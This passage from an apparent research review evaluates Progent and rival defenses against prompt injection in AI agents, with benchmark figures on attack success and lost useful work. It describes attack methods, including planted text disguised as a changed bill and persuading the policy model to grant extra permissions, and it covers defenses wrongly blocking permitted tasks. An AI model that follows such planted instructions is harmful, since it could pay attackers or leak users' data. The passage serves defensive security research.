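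Simpler defenses did worse on AgentDojo. One of them, a tool filter, uses a language model to choose the tools for a task before the agent starts and removes all the others. In 2025, 8.4% of attacks succeeded against the filter, compared with 2.2% against Progent. The gap was widest in banking, where the figures were 15.3% and 2.8%, because the filter can't allow send_money while restricting the recipient.

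Shi and colleagues also tested a classifier trained to detect injected instructions, and 7.6% of attacks got past it. It stopped every attack in the banking and travel settings, but 15.8% succeeded in the workspace setting. The overall result makes the classifier look better than it is, because it stops the agent altogether when it detects an injection, so the user's task fails along with the attack.

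Two other defenses changed only what the agent reads. Repeating the user's request after each tool call left the attack success rate at 25.9%. Putting special markers around tool results and telling the agent to ignore any instructions between them left the rate at 23.9%.

### Other models and frameworks

The rules also helped agents that were already fairly resistant to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent model, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. With Meta SecAlign 70B, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, it fell from 4.8% to 0.3%. In the 2025 tests, it fell from 7.2% to just under 1% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 34.2% to 3.5% with o3-mini. In these four cases, Progent stopped 87% to 94% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

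*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a separate system that compares an agent's calls with a plan based only on the user's request. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate by about 93%. Progent's first policies, before any updates, did about as well, so this level of protection doesn't seem to depend on the details of Progent's design.

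Shi and colleagues also evaluated Progent with agents built on four toolkits (LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK, OpenHands and AutoGen). This matters for adoption because few companies run the simple agent loop that comes with a benchmark.

### Attackers who know the defense

The attacks in these tests use wording that researchers fixed in advance. A real attacker could tailor the wording to Progent.

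Many defenses that looked strong against fixed attacks failed against adapted ones in 2025. The study by Nasr and colleagues described earlier covered defenses that detect hostile text, change the agent's prompt or train the model. Narisetty and colleagues report that that study's adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two prompting methods, more than 90% of the time against the detectors PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign. In Progent's tests, a model also called Meta SecAlign, with no other defense, had let through only 4.8% of the fixed attacks.

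Detectors can also fail against much simpler attacks. Narisetty and colleagues describe a detector, Attention Tracker, that scored perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in another test. It missed all of them when researchers made a trivial change to the separators around the planted text.

An attacker can keep rewording a message until a detector accepts it, but this doesn't work on Progent's checker. The attacker has to do harm through permitted calls or get the policy model to change the rules.

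### Attacks on the policy updates

Shi and colleagues tested three attacks on the policy model in 2025. In the first, the attacker used planted text to argue that the policy should never change, which would stop useful restrictions as well as new permissions. In the second, the attacker asked in general terms for a policy that allowed the intended action. In the third, the attacker named the specific tools the attack needed. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies, and policy updates took effect without anyone's approval.

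| Attack | Banking | Slack | Travel | Workspace | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 2.8% | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Argues against updates | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Asks for permissions in general | 12.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Names the tools to allow | 1.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The average effect was small, and Shi and colleagues concluded that Progent is robust to these attacks. But in banking, the general request for permissions raised the number of successful attacks from 4 to 18 out of 144. In travel, no attack using that request succeeded, while attacks that named the tools succeeded more often than the standard attack.

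A real attacker would use whichever wording worked best against each kind of agent. Taking the most successful of the three attacks in each setting gives 39 successes out of 629, or 6.2%. This is far below the 41.2% for an agent with no defense, but nearly three times the rate for the standard attack.

In the revised paper, Narisetty and colleagues report new tests of attacks on the policy model, with success rates from about 0.5% to 4.2%. These tests also approved every expansion automatically, so they don't measure the protection that the solver and a careful approver could add.

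### The LaunchSafe reproduction

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an independent test of Progent. Their company, LaunchSafe, has a commercial interest in such defenses, but they used Progent's public code in its default configuration and are open about the test's limits.

Narisetty and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that is much weaker than GPT-4o, both to run the agent and to write the policies. They tested the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, pairing each task with every attack in that setting. They left out the travel setting because the model kept getting stuck in long loops. They ran the whole test three times.

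Their adapted attack targeted the policy model. It presented the attacker's action as a harmless step the user had already authorized, so that the model would add the permission that action needed.

| Setting | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

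Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded even less often, at 2.6%. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the instruction made it less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. The 2.6% rate may therefore be due as much to the attack's weakness as to Progent's strength.

Excluding workspace, where the small model resisted every attack even without Progent, Progent reduced average attack success from about 39% to 6%. But the numbers of attacks are small. In banking, the adapted attack succeeded in about three cases out of 72, compared with one or two for the standard attack. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same 24 user tasks, so they provide little evidence of how Progent would do on other tasks.

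Progent also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and to 25.8% with the adapted attack. Some of the apparent security may come from the agent doing less. In Slack, for example, task completion fell by more than half. Banking gives clearer evidence, since attack success there fell from 19.0% to 1.9% while the agent completed the same share of its tasks as it did without Progent.

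The security result is better than expected from the 2025 tests, in which 13.8% of attacks succeeded when Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model from the same family, wrote and updated the policies. The agent model probably explains much of the difference. GPT-4o ran the agent in 2025 and followed more of the planted instructions than the 7-billion-parameter model did, so a badly written policy had more chances to fail.

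### Attacks that improve by trial and error

Narisetty and colleagues wrote their adapted attack by hand and didn't refine it against Progent. Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refine the planted text over six rounds. In each round, the model received a ranked list of earlier attempts, inferred what kind of defense might be in place, and wrote a new version. Ma and colleagues then planted that version and counted how often it worked. After the last round, they kept the most successful new version.

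The attacking model's only feedback was the number of successes, which a real attacker could often find out, for instance by counting payments received. It had no access to the agent's reasoning or to information about which defense was in place. Each version of the attack also had to work across different user requests, since someone who plants text in a hotel review doesn't know who will read it or why.

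Ma and colleagues ran this attack on 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. They left out the workspace setting because its long documents often kept the agents from completing either the user's task or the attacker's. GPT-4o wrote and updated the policies in the runs they measured, as it did in Progent's own tests.

| Agent model | No defense, standard attack | No defense, optimized attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, optimized attack |
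|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 52.4% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 34.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 16.5% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.9% | 8.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the optimized attack raised the success rate against the PIGuard filter from 0% to 28.0%, but barely changed it against Progent. The largest increase against Progent was about two percentage points (eight of 389 cases). Ma and colleagues ran each test only once and don't treat differences this small as findings.

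One of their examples shows why the filter failed. A user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file that the attacker has tampered with. The standard attack directly tells the agent to send money, so PIGuard removes the instruction. The optimized version looks like an ordinary bill with a notice that the payment details have changed. PIGuard doesn't flag it, and the agent pays the attacker.

This change of style gives the attacker no particular advantage against Progent's checker, but Progent can still allow a payment to a forged account number, as in the electricity bill example. In banking with GPT-4o mini, 10.4% of the optimized attacks got past Progent, its worst result in the three settings under that attack. CaMeL let none through in banking with any of the five models.

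Progent was also weak against attacks on open-ended requests, where the user leaves the choice of action to outside text, when the agent used DeepSeek-v4-Flash, one of the newer models. The optimized attack succeeded in 5 of these 24 cases, compared with 1 for the standard attack. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, 15.2% of standard attacks succeeded against Progent with GPT-4o mini, compared with 51.1% against the undefended agent.

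The true risk is probably somewhat higher than these results suggest. To save money, Ma and colleagues optimized the attacks against a version of Progent that used an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write the policies, but tested them on the version that used GPT-4o. An attacker who optimized against the target system itself would probably do better. They also required the optimized text to differ from the attacks the search started with, even if one of those worked better, which a real attacker would have no reason to do.

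Some members of the team also helped build DRIFT and ROPE, two of the rival defenses in the study. The results don't show an obvious bias against Progent. It let through fewer optimized attacks than DRIFT with two of the five agent models and more with the other three, which were two small OpenAI models and DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

### Newer agents

Progent's large headline improvements are partly due to the age of the agent model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Many newer models follow far fewer planted instructions. *Least-Privilege Auditing* includes a small test of GPT-5.2 in which the planted text reached the agent in all 20 runs, but the agent never followed it. The paper concludes that its own main results, which start from a 45.7% attack success rate, describe protection for older and more easily fooled agents.

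Twenty runs are too few to show that GPT-5.2 is safe, since a model that followed one planted instruction in ten would still have about a 12% chance of following none in twenty runs. The runs also used only the benchmark's standard attack. Even so, the result is consistent with Ma and colleagues' figures for Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent reduced the optimized attack's success rate against that model from 1.8% to 0.5%, or about five fewer successful attacks out of 389.

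Not all newer models are this resistant, however. Without a defense, DeepSeek-v4-Flash carried out 22.6% of the standard attacks, and Progent reduced this to 2.8%. Someone choosing a cheap model for a high-volume agent therefore has more to gain from the rules than someone using a model that already resists most attacks. No tests of Progent with the strongest models of late 2026 appear to have been published, so its benefit with them is unknown.

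### Attacks that still need testing

Ma and colleagues' attacker had only six rounds and no access to any model's internals. Stronger attacks use those internals to calculate which changes to the planted text would be most effective. Narisetty and colleagues list testing such attacks against Progent as future work. Those tests would matter most to companies that use open models, because attackers can download the same model and practice on it.

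A more important gap is the lack of a systematic test of attacks that use only permitted calls. Narisetty and colleagues plan to study this next. Such attacks don't need to change the policy, so they would never involve the solver or the approver.

In Progent's AgentDojo tests, hand-written rules allow read-only tools, some of which could leak data. *Least-Privilege Auditing* acknowledges that its own checks would miss an attack that leaks data only through reading. Progent could also miss such an attack unless someone classifies every read-only tool that could leak data as sensitive.

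Results from other systems suggest that attackers would benefit from looking for these openings. Bouras and colleagues report that the few attacks that succeeded against CapScope used permissions the policy had intentionally granted. Their checker worked as designed, but it could not detect that a permitted action was unwanted.

Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed up For*, tested policy quality separately from enforcement. Their system, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which draft a whole output and refine it repeatedly. CoDA applies the policy at each refinement to steer the model away from forbidden tools and recipients. When the researchers supplied correct policies, no adapted attack succeeded. When a language model chose the policies from the user's request, adapted attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and none in the other three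 settings.

The policy model in that test didn't read any hostile text, so the attacker couldn't have manipulated it. The banking policies were too loose in some cases, and the adapted attacks exploited this. *NOMOS* (2026) found a similar problem with rules that a language model extracts from written policies. With one of its automatic checks for faulty rules turned off, attacks succeeded in 14.3%, 2.1% and 7.3% of the test cases in three AgentDojo settings, all through calls that the faulty rules allowed.

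## How much useful work the rules block

Progent's rules block very little useful work on AgentDojo. In 2025 tests by Shi and colleagues, an agent running GPT-4o completed 74 of 97 tasks with Progent and 77 without it when nobody was attacking. The revised paper also reports little loss of utility. But outside researchers found much larger losses on harder tasks. In one of their tests, GPT-4o completed more than half its tasks without Progent and fewer than one in ten with it.

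Results on AgentDojo itself are more consistent. Ma and colleagues tested Progent in three of the four settings and found that it lowered utility by at most 7 percentage points. The main exception is the LaunchSafe test described earlier, in which a much smaller model lost about two-fifths of its completed tasks under attack.

Under attack, Progent even raised GPT-4o's average utility on AgentDojo, from 53.4% to 61.2%. Shi and colleagues explain that blocking the attacker's task lets the agent concentrate on the user's. Utility rose in the travel and workspace settings but fell from 79.2% to 68.1% in banking and from 64.8% to 59.1% in Slack.

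Two papers that propose rivals to Progent report larger losses of utility on other tests. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks, but utility was 69.2%, which the paper attributes to a structural limit of lists of permitted actions. That test replayed recorded runs, so the agent presumably couldn't respond to a refusal by trying something else, as it can in normal use. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports an average utility of 56.4% for Progent across three domains, 23.4 points below that of the paper's own system.

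### A benchmark with open-ended tasks

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo makes defenses look more practical than they are. They count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to plan as it goes, and the DRIFT paper gives the same count. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, for example, it is easy to predict that the agent will read the file and then send money. A defense can hold the agent to that plan and block almost no useful work.

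AgentDyn, released in February 2026, has 60 tasks, 20 each for shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life. Li and colleagues paired them with 28 attack goals to make 560 attack cases. The average task takes about 7 steps, involves 3 applications and gives the agent 33 tools to choose from. In AgentDojo, the averages are 3.5 steps, 1.4 applications and 20 tools.

Every AgentDyn task also includes at least one legitimate instruction in outside text that the agent has to follow. For example, a shop may refuse to complete an order until the agent enters a one-time code emailed to the user, or GitHub may reject an upload with a message to fetch the latest version of the code first. AgentDojo contains few instructions like these, so a defense that ignores every instruction in outside text can still score well on it.

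The attacks use AgentDojo's standard wording, but Li and colleagues put them only where a stranger could plausibly write, such as in an advertisement on a web page. They tested ten defenses with up to twelve agent models. The table gives results for two of these models, with task completion measured without attacks.

| Defense | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attacks succeeding, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks succeeding, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
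|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Progent stopped nearly all the attacks, but with GPT-4o the agent completed only 4 of the 60 tasks, compared with 32 without a defense. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it completed 15 instead of 31. Some of the drop in attack success probably comes from the agent getting stuck before it reached the planted text.

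CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the twelve models. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program, which can't adapt to what the agent finds. Missing policies may also have contributed. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would need extensive policies for each setting.

With both models in the table, the agent stayed more useful under DRIFT than under Progent. Hao Li and two other AgentDyn researchers also built DRIFT, so they had an interest in the comparison. But the benchmark doesn't consistently favor their system. With GPT-5.1, which isn't in the table, the agent completed 1.7% of tasks under DRIFT and 15.0% under Progent.

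Meta SecAlign 70B, the model trained to ignore planted instructions, completed 55.0% of tasks with no other defense. Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical approach. SecAlign was the more useful agent here, but 51 of the 560 attacks succeeded against it, compared with 10 against GPT-4o with Progent. Its utility figure is also hard to interpret, because Llama-3.3-70B, the model Meta adapted to make SecAlign, completed only 10.0% of the same tasks. Learning to resist attacks wouldn't explain such a large gain when there are no attacks, but a difference in how the two models handle tool calls might.

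### Newer models lose more and gain less

Li and colleagues also tested several newer models, which are much better at these tasks when they run without a defense.

| Agent model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, Progent | Attacks succeeding, no defense | Attacks succeeding, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0% | 23.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
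| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent cut successful attacks from 5 to 1 out of 560, but it also cut completed tasks from 43 to 10 out of 60. Few companies would accept that trade. The case for Progent is stronger with Kimi-K2.5, an open model. It stopped 64 of the 65 attacks that succeeded without it, though the agent still completed less than half as many tasks.

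These attack figures probably understate the danger to newer models. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models on the standard attack, and they acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest ones. When they adapted attacks to each scenario, success against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to 3.0%. A more determined attacker might do better, which would make the rules' protection more valuable, but the rules would still block useful work.

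### Why permissions fail on long tasks

According to Li and colleagues, Progent has difficulty assigning the right permissions when there are many tools to choose from. Its mistakes accumulate over a long task until the policy blocks almost every tool the agent still needs.

The shopping results fit this explanation. Shopping tasks are the longest, at 9.3 steps on average, and have the most tools, 39. With Progent, eight of the twelve agent models completed none of them, although one of the eight also completed none without a defense. But Li and colleagues didn't vary the number of tools and steps separately, so we can't tell from their results which matters more. Long tasks are also hard for an agent with no policy. Under attack, undefended GPT-4o completed every task that took two steps but only 23.6% of those that took more than ten.

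Judging from Progent's procedure, the first policy might block a step that the task turns out to need. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a lamp. The first policy allows the agent to search the shop, fill the cart and check out. When the agent tries to check out, the shop replies that it has emailed a code. The agent now needs to search the inbox and submit the code, but the policy may not allow either action.

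An update to the policy could add these permissions, but the policy model has to decide whether to consider an update before it sees the shop's reply. Checkout seems to be one of the calls after which the model's prompt rules out updates, so the model may never read the message about the code. Withholding the reply protects this decision from hostile text, but it also keeps the model from seeing the shop's legitimate instruction.

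A simple calculation shows why occasional mistakes matter more as tasks get longer. Let p be the chance, at each step, that the policy wrongly blocks a call the task needs, and suppose that one wrong denial is enough to make the task fail. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of getting through n steps without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of a wrong denial at each step | Tasks that survive 3.5 steps | Tasks that survive 7 steps |
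|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 93% |
| 5% | 84% | 70% |
| 10% | 69% | 48% |
| 25% | 37% | 13% |

A policy that is right 95% of the time at each step would block about 30% of the seven-step tasks that the agent could otherwise complete.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how often Progent wrongly denied a step. On AgentDojo in 2025, GPT-4o completed 74 tasks with Progent and 77 without it, which implies wrong denials at about 1% of steps. At that rate, the agent would have completed about 49% of the tasks on AgentDyn, down from 53.3% without Progent. But it completed only 6.7%, which implies wrong denials at about 26% of steps. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate is about 10%.

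So the extra length of the tasks explains only a small part of the loss. Progent must also have made many more mistakes per step, as Li and colleagues' diagnosis implies. These estimates are crude, because an agent can sometimes find a way around a refusal, and mistakes aren't independent when the same faulty policy stays in force. For example, a tool that the policy model leaves out at the second step may still be missing at the sixth.

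Researchers could replace these estimates with measurements by counting how often a policy refuses a call that the task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for judging least-privilege systems, and recommends reporting false denials, delays and the burden on users alongside the share of attacks prevented. Utility alone doesn't show whether the policy caused a failure or the agent would have failed anyway.

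### Which version of Progent the testers used

Li and colleagues almost certainly tested the earlier version of Progent, which lacked the solver and the approver. They cite Progent under its 2025 title, and AgentDyn came out three months before the revised Progent paper. They say only that they used each defense's official code or trained model.

Li and colleagues don't say whether they switched updates on, which could make a large difference. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a later run of Progent on AgentDyn using the released code, which leaves updates off by default. If Li and colleagues used the same default, they tested only the first policy, on tasks designed so that the user's request doesn't reveal everything the agent will need to do. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, updates had already restored most of the utility lost under the first policy.

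Evidence from two papers suggests that the setting isn't the whole explanation. Li and colleagues describe Progent as changing permissions while the agent works, and they blame mistakes that build up along the way. That would be an odd diagnosis if the policy never changed. Ma and colleagues also ran Progent on AgentDyn and report using GPT-4o to update the policy at each step. With Progent, their agents completed fewer than 7% of tasks using either GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 46.7% and 36.7%, respectively, without a defense.

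The confirmation isn't fully independent because three researchers worked on both papers and may have shared code. Running the same agent on AgentDyn with and without updates would easily settle the question, but no one appears to have published that comparison.

### Time and tokens

Progent also makes the agent slower. In 2025, Shi and colleagues measured an average of 13.25 seconds per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.50 seconds for the agent's own work.

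| Part of the run | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| The agent's own work | 4.50 seconds |
| Writing the first policy | 1.55 seconds |
| Updating the policy | 7.20 seconds |
| Checking tool calls against the policy | 0.002 seconds |

Almost all the extra time goes to the language model that writes and updates the rules. Checking a tool call against the rules takes two milliseconds, so hand-written rules add no delay that a user would notice. Token use follows the same pattern, and updates use four to five times as many tokens as the first policy.

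Shi and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because agents work on their own. That seems reasonable when an agent is sorting a week's email, but less so when someone is waiting for an answer in a chat window. The delay probably grows with the length of the task, because the policy model may have to act after every tool call. At the AgentDojo rate of about two seconds per step, updates would add roughly 14 seconds to a seven-step task.

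Switching updates off would cut the average to about six seconds. Shi and colleagues suggest doing this when the user's request already contains everything the agent needs. Requests in AgentDyn's tasks don't, so the users who need updates most would also be slowed the most by them. CaMeL, another design, took much longer per run than Progent in *Agent-Sentry*'s tests.

### How the defenders could respond

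A stronger policy model might make fewer mistakes, and Progent's comparison of policy models on AgentDojo supports this. The evidence on AgentDyn is incomplete. Task completion rose from 6.7% with GPT-4o as the agent to 28.3% with Kimi-K2.5, but Li and colleagues don't say which model wrote the policies in each run. Nobody seems to have varied only the policy model on AgentDyn. Models released since those runs may do much better, and a fair test would include one of them.

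Shi and colleagues have also proposed training a small model specifically to write policies. This might reduce both the mistakes and the delay, but they haven't tested it.

In the revised version, an approver can grant permissions that the agent turns out to need, but only if the policy model proposes them. The 2025 version already applied every proposed expansion automatically when updates were on, so an approver who accepted them all wouldn't restore work lost because the policy model never proposed the necessary expansion. An approver who refused some could only reduce utility further. Letting the agent send a blocked call directly to the user would help more. Progent's rules support this as a fallback, but Shi and colleagues used error messages in their tests, and neither AgentDyn paper reports trying it.

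AgentDyn's setup would also put a system that pauses to ask the user at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues found that agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so they added an instruction to complete all tasks without asking. This makes automated testing possible, but a system can't earn credit for pausing.

In some of the tasks, it would be sensible for the agent to pause. One of AgentDyn's legitimate emails tells the user that she can get discount coupons by entering her shopping account's email address on an outside website. In another, a friend asks the user to buy a light bulb and includes the login for the friend's own shopping account. Both messages look a lot like fraud. The benchmark counts it as lost work if a policy blocks the agent from acting on them, but many users would rather be asked first. Part of the measured loss may therefore be caution that some users would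 want, although this can't explain much of the drop on tasks such as downloading an electricity bill.

The simplest remedy is to allow harmless tools for every task. Shi and colleagues did this for read-only tools in their main AgentDojo tests, which probably helps explain why Progent reduced utility so little there. They don't report how much utility the agent would have lost without this. Li and colleagues don't mention doing the same for AgentDyn, so its agents may have needed permission even to search the inbox.

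Allowing reads would solve only part of the problem. In the lamp example, the agent could find the emailed code but would still need permission to submit it. Many of AgentDyn's other unexpected steps also change something, such as filling in a web form, accepting an invitation or resolving a conflict between two versions of a file. A developer could also allow some of these actions for every task, but each one would give an attacker another tool to use.

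The tasks don't seem to make a heavy loss of useful work unavoidable. *EvoSafeHarness* describes a method that automatically improves the protective software around an agent through repeated testing. Its developers tuned a version on AgentDojo and then ran it unchanged on AgentDyn, where the agent completed 75.0% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. No undefended model in Li and colleagues' tests completed that many, so the agent model was probably stronger, and the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The result is still good evidence that an agent can follow the legitimate instructions in these tasks while resisting the benchmark's attacks. It doesn't show whether a policy written by a language model can allow the same work. Testing the revised Progent on AgentDyn with a current model, updates switched on and read-only tools allowed would do much to answer that question.

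## Whether anyone can write the right policy, and who approves changes

Progent blocks so much work on AgentDyn largely because a language model grants the wrong permissions. Developers who use common agent toolkits have a more basic problem, because nothing checks a tool call's arguments unless they add a check themselves.

### What agents check by default

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public code of three toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company's services. All three let the developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before the call runs. Checking that an argument has the right type doesn't help much, because an attacker's account number has the same type as a legitimate one.

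To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that contained a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on an approved list.

The audit covers only the defaults of three toolkits, and any further checks on Stripe's own servers would not have been visible. Developers can add a check to any of the three toolkits, and other toolkits offer one as an optional component. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes a component that compares the user's identity and the call's arguments with a policy before each call.

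Cloud companies have started to sell this kind of check as a service. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one in March from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. A gateway outside the agent's code intercepts each call and compares it with rules written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. As in Progent, the service refuses any call that no rule permits, and prohibitions override permissions. AWS also lets a company run a policy in log-only mode, which records the calls the rules would have blocked without blocking them.

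Even a short rule can differ from what its author meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example meant to limit refunds to $500 or less, but its condition is "amount < 500", which excludes a refund of exactly $500. That mistake would only annoy a customer, but an early version of ScopeGate had a more dangerous one. Its spending limit let through NaN, a special value meaning "not a number," because the code's simple comparison didn't catch it.

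Anthropic's Claude Code has relied more on its users. In March 2026 it asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. It isn't clear whether those two shares are of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Either way, many people who could write their own policy chose one that permits nearly everything.

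Since August, Claude Code's default for individual and team plans has been "auto mode," where a language model rather than the user reviews tool calls. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. Organizations can also prohibit actions in this mode, even ones a user asks for.

### How often model-written policies are correct

Three studies from autumn 2026 tested whether language models can write accurate access rules in general access-control languages, which companies use to specify what each person or program may do. None tested Progent's rules, so their error rates are only a rough guide to Progent's.

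Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a Claude model translate 372 written requirements into Rego, a widely used policy language. With a single prompt, the model's policies passed all the automated checks for 15.3% of the requirements. They then built a system that splits each requirement into parts, such as the person, the action and any conditions, and sends errors back to the model. This raised the pass rate to 50.3%.

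Most of the difference arose because the single prompt produced no policy for 295 of the requirements. On the 77 where both methods produced one, 74.0% of the single-prompt policies passed, compared with 90.9% of the new system's. A missing policy is inconvenient but not dangerous if tool calls are denied by default.

Some of the single-prompt policies were dangerous because they left out conditions. For example, a requirement might let people see only their own records, but the model's rule would let them see everyone's. The model omitted the ownership condition in three of the five policies that needed it. It also omitted four of nine conditions on status, such as "pending." These policies can pass a syntax check, so a developer who only confirms that the code runs won't notice the omissions.

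The model also left out the explicit prohibition in five of the eight policies that needed one. It relied on refusal by default, which is enough if no other rule permits the action. But in Progent the task policy may permit it, so a ban on DeleteDB has to be explicit.

Larger policies give models more chances to make mistakes. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write policies for 228 real software projects from their code, comments and documentation. After automatic repairs, the policy language's official checker accepted 99% to 100% of the policies as valid. The researchers then ran test requests and compared the policies' decisions with the expected ones.

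| Policy language | Decisions that matched the tests | How complex the test cases were |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% | 81.9% depended on at most one condition |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% | 36.6% depended on six or more conditions |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% | 35.8% depended on six or more conditions |

Language models also wrote the tests. A manual review of 390 tests found that between 91.5% and 96.9% were correct, depending on the language, so some of the mismatches are errors in the tests. Still, the pattern suggests that models handle simple rules well and have more trouble when a decision depends on many conditions.

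Policies written by human developers often fail too. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of the policies already in these projects failed the official checkers. Those figures overstate how badly people write policies, because some failures had trivial causes. In one widely used monitoring project, the files became valid once the researchers added a small configuration file. Even so, a model's flawed policy can be better than the one a project already has.

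Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, ran the strictest test, using a solver to compare Cedar policies with a set of checks for each scenario. Some checks limit what the policy may permit, which is the same comparison as Progent's narrowing test but with a reference policy in place of the old one. Others specify access that the policy must grant, or require that at least one request of a certain kind can succeed. Progent's solver doesn't check for access that must be granted, so it can't detect a policy that blocks necessary work.

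| Model | Valid policies | Policies that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no extra training | 45.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on verified policies | 99.2% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, further trained with solver feedback | 99.2% | 46.9% |

One of their examples shows why valid policies are often wrong. At one company, finance managers can make payments only during business hours. The invoice must also have been approved, unless the manager is using the office network. A natural way to write this policy puts the network exception in a separate rule. That rule doesn't repeat the business-hours condition, so it also lets managers on the office network make payments at midnight.

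The two large models did better than the last column suggests, since their policies passed more than 70% of the checks in each scenario on average. They had one attempt and no training on this kind of task, whereas the small model trained on scenarios from the same 44 subject areas as the test. The result therefore doesn't show that a small model is generally better at writing policies.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that training a model for one organization could work very well. They created an imaginary company with six possible actions and a fixed vocabulary for its rules. The small model initially solved 7.8% of the company's test cases. After training on 1,024 examples, it solved 94.9% (243 of 256). A real company's requirements would probably be messier, but this is good evidence for the small, specialized policy model that Shi and colleagues proposed.

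Progent's task policies are usually simpler than the ones in these studies. A rule that limits a payment to one account has a single condition, so it is more like the OpenFGA cases than the Cedar ones. But Progent's policy model writes new rules for every request, usually with nobody testing them, and the request may omit information the model needs. In a smaller test by Mostofa and colleagues on 12 Cedar projects, policies based on code, comments and documentation matched 91.9% of the expected decisions, while those based on documentation alone matched 57.9%.

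*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) covers the task closest to Progent's. It tests whether a model, given an instruction and a computer environment, can decide which files the agent should be able to read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for all 120 tasks. According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, leading models often granted permissions the task didn't need and left out ones it did. They did better when they wrote a broad policy first and then tightened it. Progent's updates can also tighten a broad policy, and those steps don't need approval.

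### Whether models choose narrow tools

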